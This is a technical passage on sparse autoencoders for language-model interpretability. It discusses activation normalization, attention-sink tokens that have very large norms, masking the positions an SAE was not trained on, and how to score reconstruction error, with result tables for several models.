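Activations need a common scale, whichever positions stay in the training data. Lieberum and colleagues report that raw norms can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers, and between the sites within a layer where an SAE can be applied. They divided the activations by a constant before training so that hyperparameters would transfer from one site to another.

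The scale matters because the loss adds two quantities that grow at different rates. The JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope minimize

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$, the L0 penalty, is the number of active features. If all activations become ten times longer, the squared error becomes 100 times larger. The number of active features need not change, so the penalty has 100 times less influence. An L1 penalty grows tenfold with the activations and has 10 times less influence.

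A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to balance against reconstruction error, so dividing all activations by one constant matters much less. It changes neither the ranking of the features at a token nor the FVU. With Adam, the usual optimizer, the size of a training step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so the constant mainly affects the learned offsets, which move faster relative to the data when the data are small. Rescaling each token or direction separately does change what a TopK SAE learns, because it changes how much each token or direction contributes to the loss.

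### One constant for the whole dataset

Two versions are common. Lieberum and colleagues divide by the root mean square (RMS) of the norms, which gives the training data a mean squared norm of 1:

$$x' = \frac{x}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}$$

The other version, which they credit to Conerly and others (2024), gives the data a mean norm of $\sqrt{d}$, so that a typical coordinate has a size near 1:

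$$x' = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|}\,x$$

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used the same target for GPT-2, a norm of $\sqrt{768}$ (about 27.7). They do not specify whether every token has this norm or whether it is only the average across tokens. They also divided the reconstruction error by the spread of the output's coordinates, so part of their normalization is in the loss.

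The effect of a penalty coefficient depends on the target norm. Moving from a norm of 1 to a norm of $\sqrt{d}$ multiplies the squared error by $d$ and an L1 penalty by $\sqrt{d}$, but leaves an L0 penalty unchanged. In GPT-2, where $d = 768$, keeping the same balance requires an L1 coefficient 27.7 times larger or an L0 coefficient 768 times larger.

Outliers affect the two constants very differently. Take the earlier example, in which 99 of every 100 tokens have length 1 and the other has length 40. The RMS is $\sqrt{(99 + 1600)/100} = 4.12$, the mean norm is 1.39 and the median norm is 1. The table uses a target of 1 in each case and shows how strongly each penalty acts on ordinary tokens, relative to their reconstruction loss, compared with data that have no outliers:

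| Constant | Value | Ordinary length | Long length | L1 penalty | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS norm | 4.12 | 0.24 | 9.7 | 4.1 times | 17 times |
| Mean norm | 1.39 | 0.72 | 28.8 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Median norm | 1 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

An L1 penalty makes feature activations too small, and scaling the inputs down increases the relative error. Suppose that a token lies exactly along one feature and has length $a$. The loss $(a - z)^2 + \beta z$ is lowest at $z = a - \beta/2$. With $\beta = 0.2$, an ordinary token of length 1 gets an activation of 0.9, which is 10% too low. If scaling reduces its length to 0.24, the activation is 0.14, which is about 40% too low. The activation for the long token, at length 9.7, is only 1% too low.

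With an L0 penalty, the SAE loses weak features instead. Activating a feature that removes a component of length $b$ from the error lowers the loss only if $b^2 > \lambda$. After the activations are divided by 4.12, a component must be 4.12 times as long in the original units to meet this condition.

A suitable bandwidth for JumpReLU training also depends on the scale of the activations. The bandwidth sets how close a value must be to a threshold to affect that threshold's updates. Lieberum and colleagues chose 0.001 for data with a mean squared norm of 1. They found that a large bandwidth gives sparse but less accurate SAEs, and that thresholds fail to train at all if the bandwidth is too small. If outliers shrink the ordinary tokens to a quarter of their intended length, the same bandwidth is four times as wide relative to those tokens.

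Normalizing by the median norm keeps ordinary tokens at the intended scale, however long the outliers are. But dividing every vector by the same constant doesn't change the ratio between the long and ordinary vectors, so the long token still accounts for 94% of the total squared norm. Relative to reconstruction loss, an L1 penalty is also 40 times weaker at the long token than at an ordinary one, and an L0 penalty is 1,600 times weaker, so an SAE trained with either penalty can activate many more features at the long token.

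### The tokens behind the constant

The normalization constant should come from exactly the tokens that the SAE trains on, after all exclusions. Lieberum and colleagues apply their exclusions when they collect activations, before they normalize. It is easy to forget the exclusions when estimating the constant from a separate sample.

If the sample includes the high-norm positions and the training data do not, every training token in the example has length 0.24 instead of 1. The SAE will be sparser or less accurate than intended, with no obvious sign of the cause. The error also varies by layer, which defeats the purpose of normalizing. Delisle and Tan measured PC1 shares in Qwen3-8B with and without high-norm tokens, and we can estimate the error from these if we assume that the variance outside PC1 stays about the same. An RMS constant that included those tokens would be about 18 times too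 large at layer 7, 10 times at layer 18 and 1.9 times at layer 30. The same L0 coefficient would then act about 335, 108 and 3.7 times too strongly at those layers.

The opposite mismatch, with long vectors in the training data but not in the sample, is less harmful because ordinary tokens still have length 1, as intended. But an SAE that outputs zero then has a loss of 17 instead of 1, so settings tuned to the size of the loss or gradient, such as a gradient clipping threshold, may no longer work well.

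When the high-norm positions stay in the training data, the RMS is a poor choice even if the sample matches that data. The RMS is still 4.12, and ordinary tokens still get too strong a penalty, so the median is safer.

The normalization constant has to stay fixed after training. Suppose a user recomputes it on 20-token prompts that each contain one long vector. The RMS rises to 9.0 because long vectors are five times as common as they were in training. Ordinary token vectors shrink to a length of 0.11, less than half their length during training, and many features will no longer reach their thresholds.

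Folding the constant into the weights avoids this. Lieberum and colleagues did so before release, along with the offset that they subtract ahead of the encoder. During training, a JumpReLU SAE of this kind computes

$$z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta\big(W_{enc}(x/c - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = c\,(Dz + b_{dec})$$

where $\theta$ holds the thresholds. One way to get the same reconstruction directly from $x$ is to leave $W_{enc}$ and $D$ as they are and replace the rest:

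$$b_{enc}' = c\,(b_{enc} - W_{enc}b_{dec}), \qquad \theta' = c\,\theta, \qquad b_{dec}' = c\,b_{dec}$$

The encoder no longer subtracts $b_{dec}$, and all feature activations are $c$ times larger, in the language model's own units. The method also works for ReLU and TopK, because multiplying every value by the same positive number does not change which features are active. Running both versions on the same batch is a quick check, since the reconstructions should agree up to rounding. Users must give the new version raw activations, because dividing them by $c$ first would scale them down twice.

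### Dividing each token by its own norm

Per-token scaling gives every vector the same length, so a long vector counts no more than any other. In the example, the long token's share of the total squared norm falls from 94% to 1%. In the version that Delisle and Tan tested, the SAE reads

$$u = \frac{x-\mu}{\|x-\mu\|}$$

and its output $\hat{u}$ becomes a reconstruction of the original activation through

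$$\hat{x} = \mu + \|x-\mu\|\,\hat{u}$$

OpenAI's SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, center each vector across its coordinates first:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad u = \frac{x-\bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\|x-\bar{x}\mathbf{1}\|}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a number that differs from token to token, and $\mu$ is one vector for the whole dataset. Together, the two steps do what LayerNorm does at the start of each block in GPT-2, apart from a constant factor and LayerNorm's learned parameters.

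The division removes the outliers, and the centering barely changes them. In LLaMA2-13B, the two massive activations are about −1,277.5 and −787.8. In a vector where the other coordinates are zero, they average −0.40 over 5,120 coordinates, and subtracting this average shortens the vector by less than 0.1%.

Gao and colleagues trained on contexts of only 64 tokens, so first positions made up 1.6% of their data. Without the division, a first vector 40 times as long as the others would account for 96% of the squared norm. Delisle and Tan's scores for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs suggest that the method works well. Using the same calculation as for the other published suites, PC1 holds at least 91% of the variance in the raw activations but only about 3% in the normalized ones.

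Per-token scaling cannot be folded into the weights, because the scaling factor varies by token. Delisle and Tan could use the released weights of Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope directly, but for OpenAI's SAEs they had to center and normalize each activation themselves.

### What the division discards

Dividing each activation vector by its length leaves the SAE with only the vector's direction. If a language model uses the length to mark certain tokens, no feature can represent that length, although a feature may still activate on the direction that long vectors share. Normalization also shrinks the differences between high-norm tokens, which makes them harder to detect. If two of these tokens share a constant part of length 40 and differ by a vector of length 1, the difference has a length of about 0.025 after normalization.

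An activation's length still matters to the rest of the model, because each block adds its output to the unnormalized residual stream. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns an ordinary activation of length 1 by 45 degrees, but one of length 40 by only 1.4 degrees. Researchers who replace activations with SAE reconstructions therefore have to restore the original norms first, or later blocks will turn the activations at high-norm positions far too much.

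The usual way to restore an input's original scale after normalization is to save its norm and multiply the decoder's output by that norm. Elimadi (2026) does this in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, which compares GPT-2 with a version trained to resist small adversarial changes to its token embeddings. Elimadi multiplies each vector by $\sqrt{d}/\|x\|$ before encoding and restores its original scale after decoding.

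The saved norm is one extra number per token that reaches the output without passing through any feature, so researchers cannot find its effect by setting features to zero. Feature activations also no longer share a scale across tokens. An activation of 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.5 at an ordinary token and of length 20 at the high-norm one, so researchers need to multiply by the norm when they compare a feature across tokens or add its direction to steer the model.

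Restoring the norm also magnifies the errors. If the SAE reconstructs every normalized vector with an error of 10% of its length, the error in the original units is 0.1 at an ordinary token and 4 at the long one. The long token then accounts for 94% of the squared error again, even though it had little influence on training. The measured difference between SAEs can also depend on the units. In Elimadi's comparison, the error for the adversarially trained model was 2.65% lower than for the standard model in the original units, but about 12% lower in the normalized ones.

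### PCA whitening

Whitening rescales directions instead of tokens. It expresses each centered activation in terms of its principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has the same variance. Delisle and Tan use a regularized version:

$$y = (x-\mu)\,V\,\mathrm{diag}\big((\lambda_i+\epsilon)^{-1/2}\big), \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-4}\lambda_1$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal components, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th one. Without $\epsilon$, the transformation would greatly stretch directions with almost no variance. The transformation is the same for every token, so inverting it after reconstruction doesn't require storing extra numbers for each token.

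Full whitening removes the effect of an outlier's original length. If a fraction $p$ of the tokens share one long vector that sets the direction of PC1, that vector lies about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations from the mean along PC1. If one token in 100 has this vector, the distance is about 10 standard deviations, whether the vector was 40 or 400 times the ordinary length. An ordinary whitened vector in GPT-2 has length about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$, so a value of 10 along PC1 hardly stands out.

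The regularized version can behave very differently because $\epsilon$ depends on PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the other 3,583 directions together have only about 0.12% of the variance of PC1, and their average variance is almost 300 times smaller than $\epsilon$. So $\epsilon$ determines the divisor for nearly all of them, and they keep roughly their original proportions instead of being equalized. The procedure mainly shrinks PC1, by a factor of about 100 relative to the other directions.

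Excluding the high-norm tokens changes the transformation even if the formula stays the same. In GPT-2, leaving out the first position lowers $\lambda_1$ by a factor of about 700, judging by the PC1 shares. Because $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\lambda_1$, it falls from about twice the average variance of the other directions to 0.3% of it, and the whitening becomes nearly complete. Setting $\epsilon$ relative to the median variance instead would make the result depend much less on the outliers.

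### The comparison on four models

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with each kind of preprocessing, using three seeds per method. They undid the preprocessing before scoring, so all results are in the original units. "None" in the table means that they only subtracted the mean. "Unit norm" is division by the norm, and "coordinate norm" adds the centering across coordinates. Content FVU is the FVU outside PC1, and the last column is the next-token loss of the language model when it runs on the reconstructions:

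| Model | Preprocessing | Content FVU | Total FVU | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 0.137 | 0.0043 | 4.114 |
| | Unit norm | 0.138 | 0.0044 | 4.129 |
| | Coordinate norm | 0.138 | 0.0044 | 4.129 |
| | Whitening | 0.134 | 0.0049 | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | None | 0.221 | 0.0091 | 3.196 |
| | Unit norm | 0.222 | 0.0091 | 3.193 |
| | Coordinate norm | 0.222 | 0.0091 | 3.201 |
| | Whitening | 0.218 | 0.0095 | 3.202 |
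| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 0.323 | 0.0004 | 2.505 |
| | Coordinate norm | 0.474 | 0.0006 | 2.656 |
| | Whitening | 0.196 | 0.0010 | 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 0.198 | 0.0440 | 3.042 |
| | Coordinate norm | 0.195 | 0.0434 | 3.038 |
| | Whitening | 0.200 | 0.0491 | 3.041 |

Per-token scaling made little difference to content FVU in three of the models but raised it from 0.32 to 0.47 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Magnified errors on high-norm tokens probably explain the increase. These tokens make up 1.9% of the tokens in Qwen, and the PC1 share implies that their vectors are about 200 times as long as ordinary ones. At that length, a squared error of 0.02% of their squared length adds about 0.15 to content FVU, which is the whole increase. Training an SAE on vectors of equal length does little to make it that precise.

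The SAE with coordinate norm may therefore be no worse than the others on ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan scored several methods on ordinary tokens alone, but not coordinate norm. The rise of 0.15 in next-token loss matters to anyone who runs Qwen on the reconstructions, but it does not show that the features for ordinary text are worse.

Whitening lowered content FVU by 39% in Qwen-2.5-7B, about as much as removing PC1 from the training data (38%), possibly because whitening mainly shrinks PC1 in this model. On ordinary tokens alone, whitening lowered content FVU by 18%, from 0.278 to 0.228, so the benefit extended beyond the outliers. In the other three models, whitening changed content FVU by less than 2%.

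Whitening raised total FVU in every model, and by a factor of 2.4 in Qwen. After whitening, PC1 no longer dominates the variance, so the SAE reconstructs it less precisely, and undoing the whitening magnifies the error. In Qwen, the error along PC1 is only 0.07% of PC1's variance but about three quarters of the total error. The next-token loss still fell, so the higher total FVU did no visible harm. In GPT-2, by contrast, the next-token loss rose even though content FVU fell slightly.

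Reconstruction scores may also understate the value of whitening. Delisle and Tan report that *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) found that whitening improves sparse probing for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, though it makes reconstruction less accurate. Sparse probing tests how well a simple classifier can recognize a property of the text, such as its sentiment, from a handful of features. Delisle and Tan report no probing results for their own whitened SAEs, so it is unclear whether the improvement comes from shrinking PC1 or from equalizing the other directions.

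Whitening also complicates comparisons between features, because undoing it changes the angles between them. In Qwen, the inverse transformation stretches PC1 about 100 times as much as most other directions. A feature with a cosine of 0.01 with PC1 in the whitened space can therefore be at 45 degrees to it in the original space. Sharing rates and PC1 alignments for a whitened SAE depend heavily on which space is used to measure them.

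### The Normalized SAE

Another proposal, the Normalized SAE, leaves the inputs alone and limits the feature activations instead:

$$z = \tanh\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x+b_{enc}+\eta)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

The tanh function keeps every activation below 1, and the columns of $D$ can have any length. The random noise $\eta$ during training is meant to keep the SAE from avoiding the L1 penalty by using tiny activations and very long columns. The noise changes small activations much more than those near 1, where tanh is almost flat, so the loss is lowest when activations are either 0 or close to 1. The L1 penalty then roughly counts the active features. Its coefficient is a fixed number times the square of the layer's mean norm, so that the penalty scales with the squared error from layer to layer.

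In small trials on GPT-2, this design removed the link between a layer's mean norm and the number of active features. It trained more slowly than an ordinary SAE and had slightly higher reconstruction error.

The trials included no separate analysis of high-norm positions, but the formula suggests how the design would treat them. Since no activation can exceed 1, the active columns need a combined length of at least 40 to rebuild a vector of length 40. A column of length 40 could help reconstruct an ordinary token only at an activation of about 0.025, which would be too small to distinguish from the noise. High-norm positions would therefore tend to get their own long columns. The penalty would be nearly twice as strong as without outliers ($1.39^2 = 1.93$), compared with 17 times as strong for an L0 penalty under RMS scaling. But the squared error is still in the original units, so the long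 vectors would dominate it as they do in an ordinary SAE.

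## What an SAE does at positions left out of its training

High-norm positions left out of an SAE's training data still occur in the language model. Every text contains the sink, so running the SAE on a whole text includes positions it never learned to reconstruct. At those positions, the SAE's output can have a larger norm than the sink's original activation and point in a mostly different direction. If this output replaces the activation in the model, it affects every later token that attends to the sink.

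### Why the encoder fails on long vectors

The encoder is linear until its last step. Before the threshold, feature $j$ has the value

$$p_j = w_j \cdot (x - \mu - b_{dec}) + b_j$$

The encoder in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, $\sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, has the same structure, with $\sigma$ as the threshold function. If the centered activation becomes 40 times longer, the first term becomes 40 times larger, but $b_j$ and the threshold stay the same.

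Suppose ordinary vectors have length 1, the sink has length 40, and a feature has no bias, a threshold of 0.3 and a unit-length encoder direction whose cosine with the sink is 0.05. An ordinary vector in the sink's direction would give this feature a value of 0.05, which is too small to activate it. The sink gives it a value of 2, twice the maximum an ordinary vector can produce.

Many features respond like this at once. For a rough estimate, suppose that GPT-2's 3,072 features point in random directions and that each feature's encoder and decoder directions are the same. About 1,280 of them would exceed the threshold at the sink. Their sum would have a length of about 80 along the sink, twice what it should be, and about 56 perpendicular to it. The squared error would be three times the sink's squared length.

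TopK limits the error because it keeps only 64 features. Under the same assumptions, a TopK SAE would reconstruct half of the sink vector and add a perpendicular component of length 28, so the squared error would be about 75% of the sink's squared length. Trained features can do worse than random ones because they overlap more and their errors can add up. If ordinary tokens hardly vary along the sink's direction, the dictionary also has no feature pointing in that direction.

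Training never penalizes errors at excluded positions, so small differences between training runs can have large effects there. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used this to stress-test eleven recipes for training one SAE design on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The recipes differed in how many bits they used for the weights, the matrix multiplications or the optimizer's stored values. The reconstruction error at sequence-start positions, which Goodfire had held out of training, separated the recipes. With 8-bit matrix multiplications, the error there was 0.984 times the full-precision error, though this figure comes from a single seed.

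### The norm-filter experiment

Delisle and Tan measured the failure in four models. They dropped every training activation whose centered norm exceeded ten times the median, trained SAEs on the rest, and compared them with SAEs trained on all tokens. The scores are averages over three seeds on 64 held-out sequences. The first two columns of scores cover all tokens, and the last covers only tokens below the cutoff:

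| Model | Trained on | Total FVU | Next-token loss | Content FVU below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All tokens | 0.004 | 4.11 | 0.136 |
| | Filtered tokens | 3.53 | 5.32 | 0.134 |
| Pythia-1.4B | All tokens | 0.009 | 3.20 | 0.229 |
| | Filtered tokens | 0.080 | 3.50 | 0.228 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | All tokens | 0.0004 | 2.50 | 0.278 |
| | Filtered tokens | 0.315 | 2.87 | 0.343 |
| Gemma-2-2B | All tokens | 0.044 | 3.04 | 0.198 |
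| | Filtered tokens | 6.44 | 3.77 | 0.195 |

An SAE that outputs the mean activation at every token has an FVU of 1. The filtered SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B have FVUs several times higher, and nearly all of the error comes from the 1–2% of tokens left out of their training.

Combining the total and content FVU shows where the error lies. At a high-norm token, the SAE's output has a sideways part about 1.6 times as long as the activation it should rebuild in GPT-2, and about 2.6 times as long in Gemma-2-2B. In both models, the error along PC1 also exceeds PC1's variance. By contrast, the filtered SAEs for Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B still rebuild PC1 to within about 0.4% of its variance. Perhaps they learned its direction from some training tokens just below the cutoff.

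Filtering helps only slightly on ordinary tokens. It lowered content FVU by 1.5% in GPT-2, 1.4% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.4% in Pythia-1.4B. When Delisle and Tan instead removed PC1 before training and added it back to the output, content FVU fell by a similar amount (1.3%, 1.2% and 0.6%), and the SAE did not fail at the high-norm positions.

### Why filtering did not help in Qwen-2.5-7B

In Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering made the reconstruction of ordinary tokens worse. The scores imply that about 95% of the variance below the cutoff, measured from the overall mean, still lies along PC1. Most of that variance probably comes from a constant offset, not from long vectors that the filter missed.

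The overall mean includes the high-norm tokens, which make up 1.9% of Qwen's tokens and have norms about 200 times as large as ordinary ones. They shift the mean by about four times the norm of an ordinary token. Measured from that mean, every ordinary token has the same offset, whose squared length is about 15 times that of the rest of the token. The offset alone would therefore account for 94% of the total squared length.

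Delisle and Tan do not say whether they recomputed the mean after filtering. If they kept the old one, the offset was in every training vector, and the SAE's learned bias probably moved too slowly to absorb it. At their learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, 20,000 steps of Adam can move each coordinate of the bias by only about 6 units. The offset has a norm of about 280, probably concentrated in a few coordinates. The SAE would then have to use features to reconstruct a constant at every token.

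Removing PC1 also removes the offset, and it lowered content FVU on the same tokens from 0.278 to 0.236, which supports this explanation. The offset would explain why filtering did not help in Qwen, but not why the filtered SAE did worse than the unfiltered one, which had the same offset. Recomputing the mean after filtering takes little compute and avoids the offset.

### Qwen-Scope with and without the longest vectors

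Delisle and Tan found the same failure in *Qwen-Scope*, the suite trained without extremely long activations. They tested six of its SAEs for Qwen3-8B on all tokens and again without the long vectors. The table gives total FVU for SAEs with 50 or 100 active features per token. The last column leaves out activations above ten times the median norm, about 0.8% of the tokens:

| Layer | Active features | All tokens | Without the longest vectors |
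|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 100 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

At layer 7, a user who scored the SAE on all tokens together would conclude it had learned nothing, although it reconstructs more than 99% of them reasonably well. Allowing more active features improves the score on ordinary tokens but worsens the combined score, as expected if the additional features mostly add errors at the sink.

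Total FVU is more misleading at layer 18, because including the sinks improves it. The SAE recovers most of the sinks' very large squared length, which hides a large error in other directions. With 50 active features, content FVU is 20.8 on all tokens and 0.34 without the sinks.

At layer 30, content FVU is about the same with the sinks (0.30) as without them (0.31), so the SAE reconstructs both kinds of token equally well. The sinks are only about 19 times as long as ordinary vectors, so they may have fallen below the Qwen Team's unpublished cutoff and been included in this SAE's training.

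### How a bad sink harms the rest of the text

Heads with no useful information to add at a token put their attention on the sink. Suppose a head gives the sink 90% of its weight and spreads the other 10% over ordinary tokens. If the SAE's reconstruction of the sink no longer matches the head's queries, ordinary tokens receive nearly all the weight, and the head adds about ten times as much of their content to the residual stream as before. This can happen at every later position and in every head that relied on the sink.

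The full results from Delisle and Tan for replacing the PC1 coefficient with its overall or position-specific mean, without an SAE, show how much this dependence varies between models. As a control, they removed a random direction instead. The figures are next-token losses in nats:

| Model | Unedited | Overall mean | Mean at each position | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
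| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 | 3.01 |

The position-specific mean recovers all of the lost performance in Llama-3.1-8B, but only about two thirds in Qwen-2.5-7B and a quarter in Pythia-6.9B, probably because some sinks in the latter two models vary in position.

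The overall mean also distorts ordinary tokens, so the second column includes that damage as well as the loss of the sink. In Qwen, it shifts each ordinary token toward the sink by about four times the usual length of an ordinary token. RMSNorm then shrinks everything else in that token to about a quarter of its usual size. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift is only about 0.6 times the usual length and the shrinkage about 15%, so most of the increase there probably comes from the missing sink. Mean ablation, a common method in circuit analysis that replaces a component with its average, can cause the same distortion if the average includes high-norm tokens.

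Another experiment by Delisle and Tan avoids most of this side effect. They removed PC1 from the output of an early feed-forward block that writes much of it, which should hardly change ordinary tokens. The loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 10.11 in Qwen-2.5-7B. They then restored the original PC1 coefficient at the middle layer, where their SAEs read the activations. The loss stayed high, at 10.82 in Llama and 10.38 in Qwen. The attention heads between the two edits had already run without a proper sink, and their errors had presumably spread to other positions. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, removing PC1 from the early block hardly changed the loss, perhaps because several blocks write parts of PC1.

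The loss increases from replacing PC1 with its mean also help to explain the filtered SAEs' results. In GPT-2, the filtered SAE raised the loss by 1.21 nats compared with the unfiltered one, while replacing PC1 with its mean raised it by 0.80 nats. In Gemma-2-2B, the increases were 0.73 and 0.18 nats. In both models, therefore, reconstructing the sink badly raised the loss more than using an average value. In Qwen, the filtered SAE still reconstructed PC1 well, and the loss rose by only 0.36 nats, compared with 5.87 nats when the mean replaced PC1.

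### Masking excluded positions at inference

The remedy is to keep the model's own activation wherever the training rule would have excluded the token. If $E$ is the set of those positions, the activation passed to the next layer is

$$x'_t = \begin{cases} x_t & \text{if } t \in E \\ \hat{x}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The same mask applies to every use of the SAE:

- **Splicing.** Replace activations with reconstructions only outside $E$, and report what share of positions the mask covers.
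- **Feature activations.** Set them to zero at positions in $E$ before counting how often features fire or collecting the texts that activate them most. Otherwise the sink can appear at the top of many features' lists with values that have nothing to do with their meaning.
- **Steering.** Add feature directions only outside $E$. Setting a feature to a chosen value is especially risky at a sink. If the feature reads 4 there by accident, setting it to zero subtracts a vector four times as long as an ordinary activation.
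- **Circuit analysis.** Treat the activations at positions in $E$ as fixed inputs rather than as sums of features. Later tokens can still attend to them, but the analysis should not credit that influence to features that fired there by accident.

The mask should also apply when ranking features by importance. In one GPT-2 experiment, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without the first position but included it when ranking features. Only 40% of the top 50 features recurred in another run, compared with 65% for SAEs trained without PC1. Errors at the first position could account for part of this gap. Delisle and Tan did not test this by repeating the ranking for these SAEs without the first position.

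Steering by differences can avoid the problem without a mask. To change a prompt's grammar, Delisle and Tan compared the feature activations $z_j$ for the original prompt with those for an altered version, the "donor", and added only the difference:

$$h'_r = h_r + \lambda \sum_{j \in J} \big[z_j(h_d) - z_j(h_r)\big]\, d_j$$

Here $h_r$ and $h_d$ are the activations for the original and donor prompts, $J$ is the set of selected features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit does not change the part of $h_r$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If both prompts begin with the same BOS token, the SAE has the same reconstruction error at that position in both, and the difference is zero. This does not work when the first token differs between the prompts, as it can in GPT-2.

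If training used a norm filter, the mask should use the same numerical cutoff, because one recomputed from a single short prompt could be quite different. During text generation, the filter also has to check each new token, since a period or a newline may become a sink. When several layers have SAEs, the mask should keep the activation from the current run. Using one saved from an unedited run would undo the effect of earlier edits on sinks that occur later in the text.

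### Missing and doubled BOS tokens

A mask works only if the sinks fall at the positions it excludes. When another token becomes the sink, as in Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, a mask that excludes only special tokens does not cover it, so the SAE receives a vector with a very large norm at what looks like an ordinary word.

This kind of error can occur with the lookup tables that Dooms and Wilhelm added to SAEs. If someone computes a token's lookup vector by running the token alone, without BOS, the token can acquire a massive activation that it would not have later in a text. In tests on GPT-2 and Gemma models, inputs of two or more tokens gave activations closer to those in real text than single-token inputs did. Even BOS followed by an unrelated token gave a better match than the token by itself. GPT-2 SAEs with lookup tables also reconstructed activations less accurately when the lookup vectors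 came from single-token inputs.

A doubled BOS can arise when a chat template already contains the token and the tokenizer adds another. The second BOS can attend only to itself and the identical token before it, so in models like Llama and Mistral it should reach the same hidden state as the first, as Gu and colleagues' result for repeated tokens implies. The text then starts with two sinks. A mask covers both if it applies to every BOS token, but not if it applies only to the first position. There seems to be no published measurement of how much a doubled BOS alone harms an SAE's output.

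Software can also apply the wrong setting without warning. SAELens, an open-source library for training and running SAEs, stores whether to add a BOS token in each SAE's metadata. Its change log, Decode Research's *Releases* (2025), lists a fix to example notebooks that looked for this setting in the wrong place. The entry contains no information on whether the error affected any results.

SAEs can also perform poorly on texts longer than those used in training. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports a next-token loss of 3.33 with the layer 1 SAE in place and 3.45 with the layer 7 SAE, compared with about 3.3 for the unmodified model. Another researcher tested these SAEs on longer texts and got losses of 6.45 and 4.38, respectively. Cutting the texts to 128 tokens, the length used in training, reproduced the published results. GPT-2 has a separate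 learned vector for each position, so the SAEs had not been trained on the vectors for later positions. SAEs for a Pythia model, which encodes positions differently, did not have this problem.

Two short checks before using any SAE can catch these mismatches. The first is to print the first few tokens of a prompt and count the BOS tokens. The second is to plot the reconstruction error by position on a few dozen texts. A spike at the start suggests a missing mask or a wrong BOS setting, isolated spikes later suggest sinks that the mask missed, and a steady rise beyond some position suggests that the texts are longer than those in training.

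## Scoring reconstruction when a few positions hold most of the variance

An SAE's FVU depends on the test tokens as well as on the SAE. When a few sinks hold most of the variance, an SAE can get a nearly perfect score by reconstructing them, even if it misses a third of the variation in every other direction.

### Splitting FVU along PC1

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the error at one token. It has a part along PC1, $e_\parallel$, and a part perpendicular to it, $e_\perp$, with $\|e\|^2 = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2$. The centered activation $x - \mu$ splits in the same way. Summing over all tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

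$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}$$

Here $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance among the test tokens. Each FVU on the right divides the error in one part by the variance in that same part. In the standard SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Ignoring it leaves a simple rule:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{content} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{total}}{1-w_1}$$

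Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B have a total FVU of 0.00037, so they explain 99.96% of the variance. But PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, so storing only each token's PC1 coefficient would explain that much. All other directions hold the remaining 0.112%, and the SAEs leave a third of that unexplained (0.00037 / 0.00112 = 0.33).

The table gives results for seven models on 200,000 test tokens from WikiText:

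| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

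The Qwen SAEs have about 1/180 the total FVU of the Gemma-2-9B SAEs, but the highest content FVU in the table. They still do better than picking the best 64 principal components for each token, leaving PC1 aside. Delisle and Tan found that this method gave a content FVU of 0.47 in Qwen, compared with 0.32 for an SAE on the same tokens.

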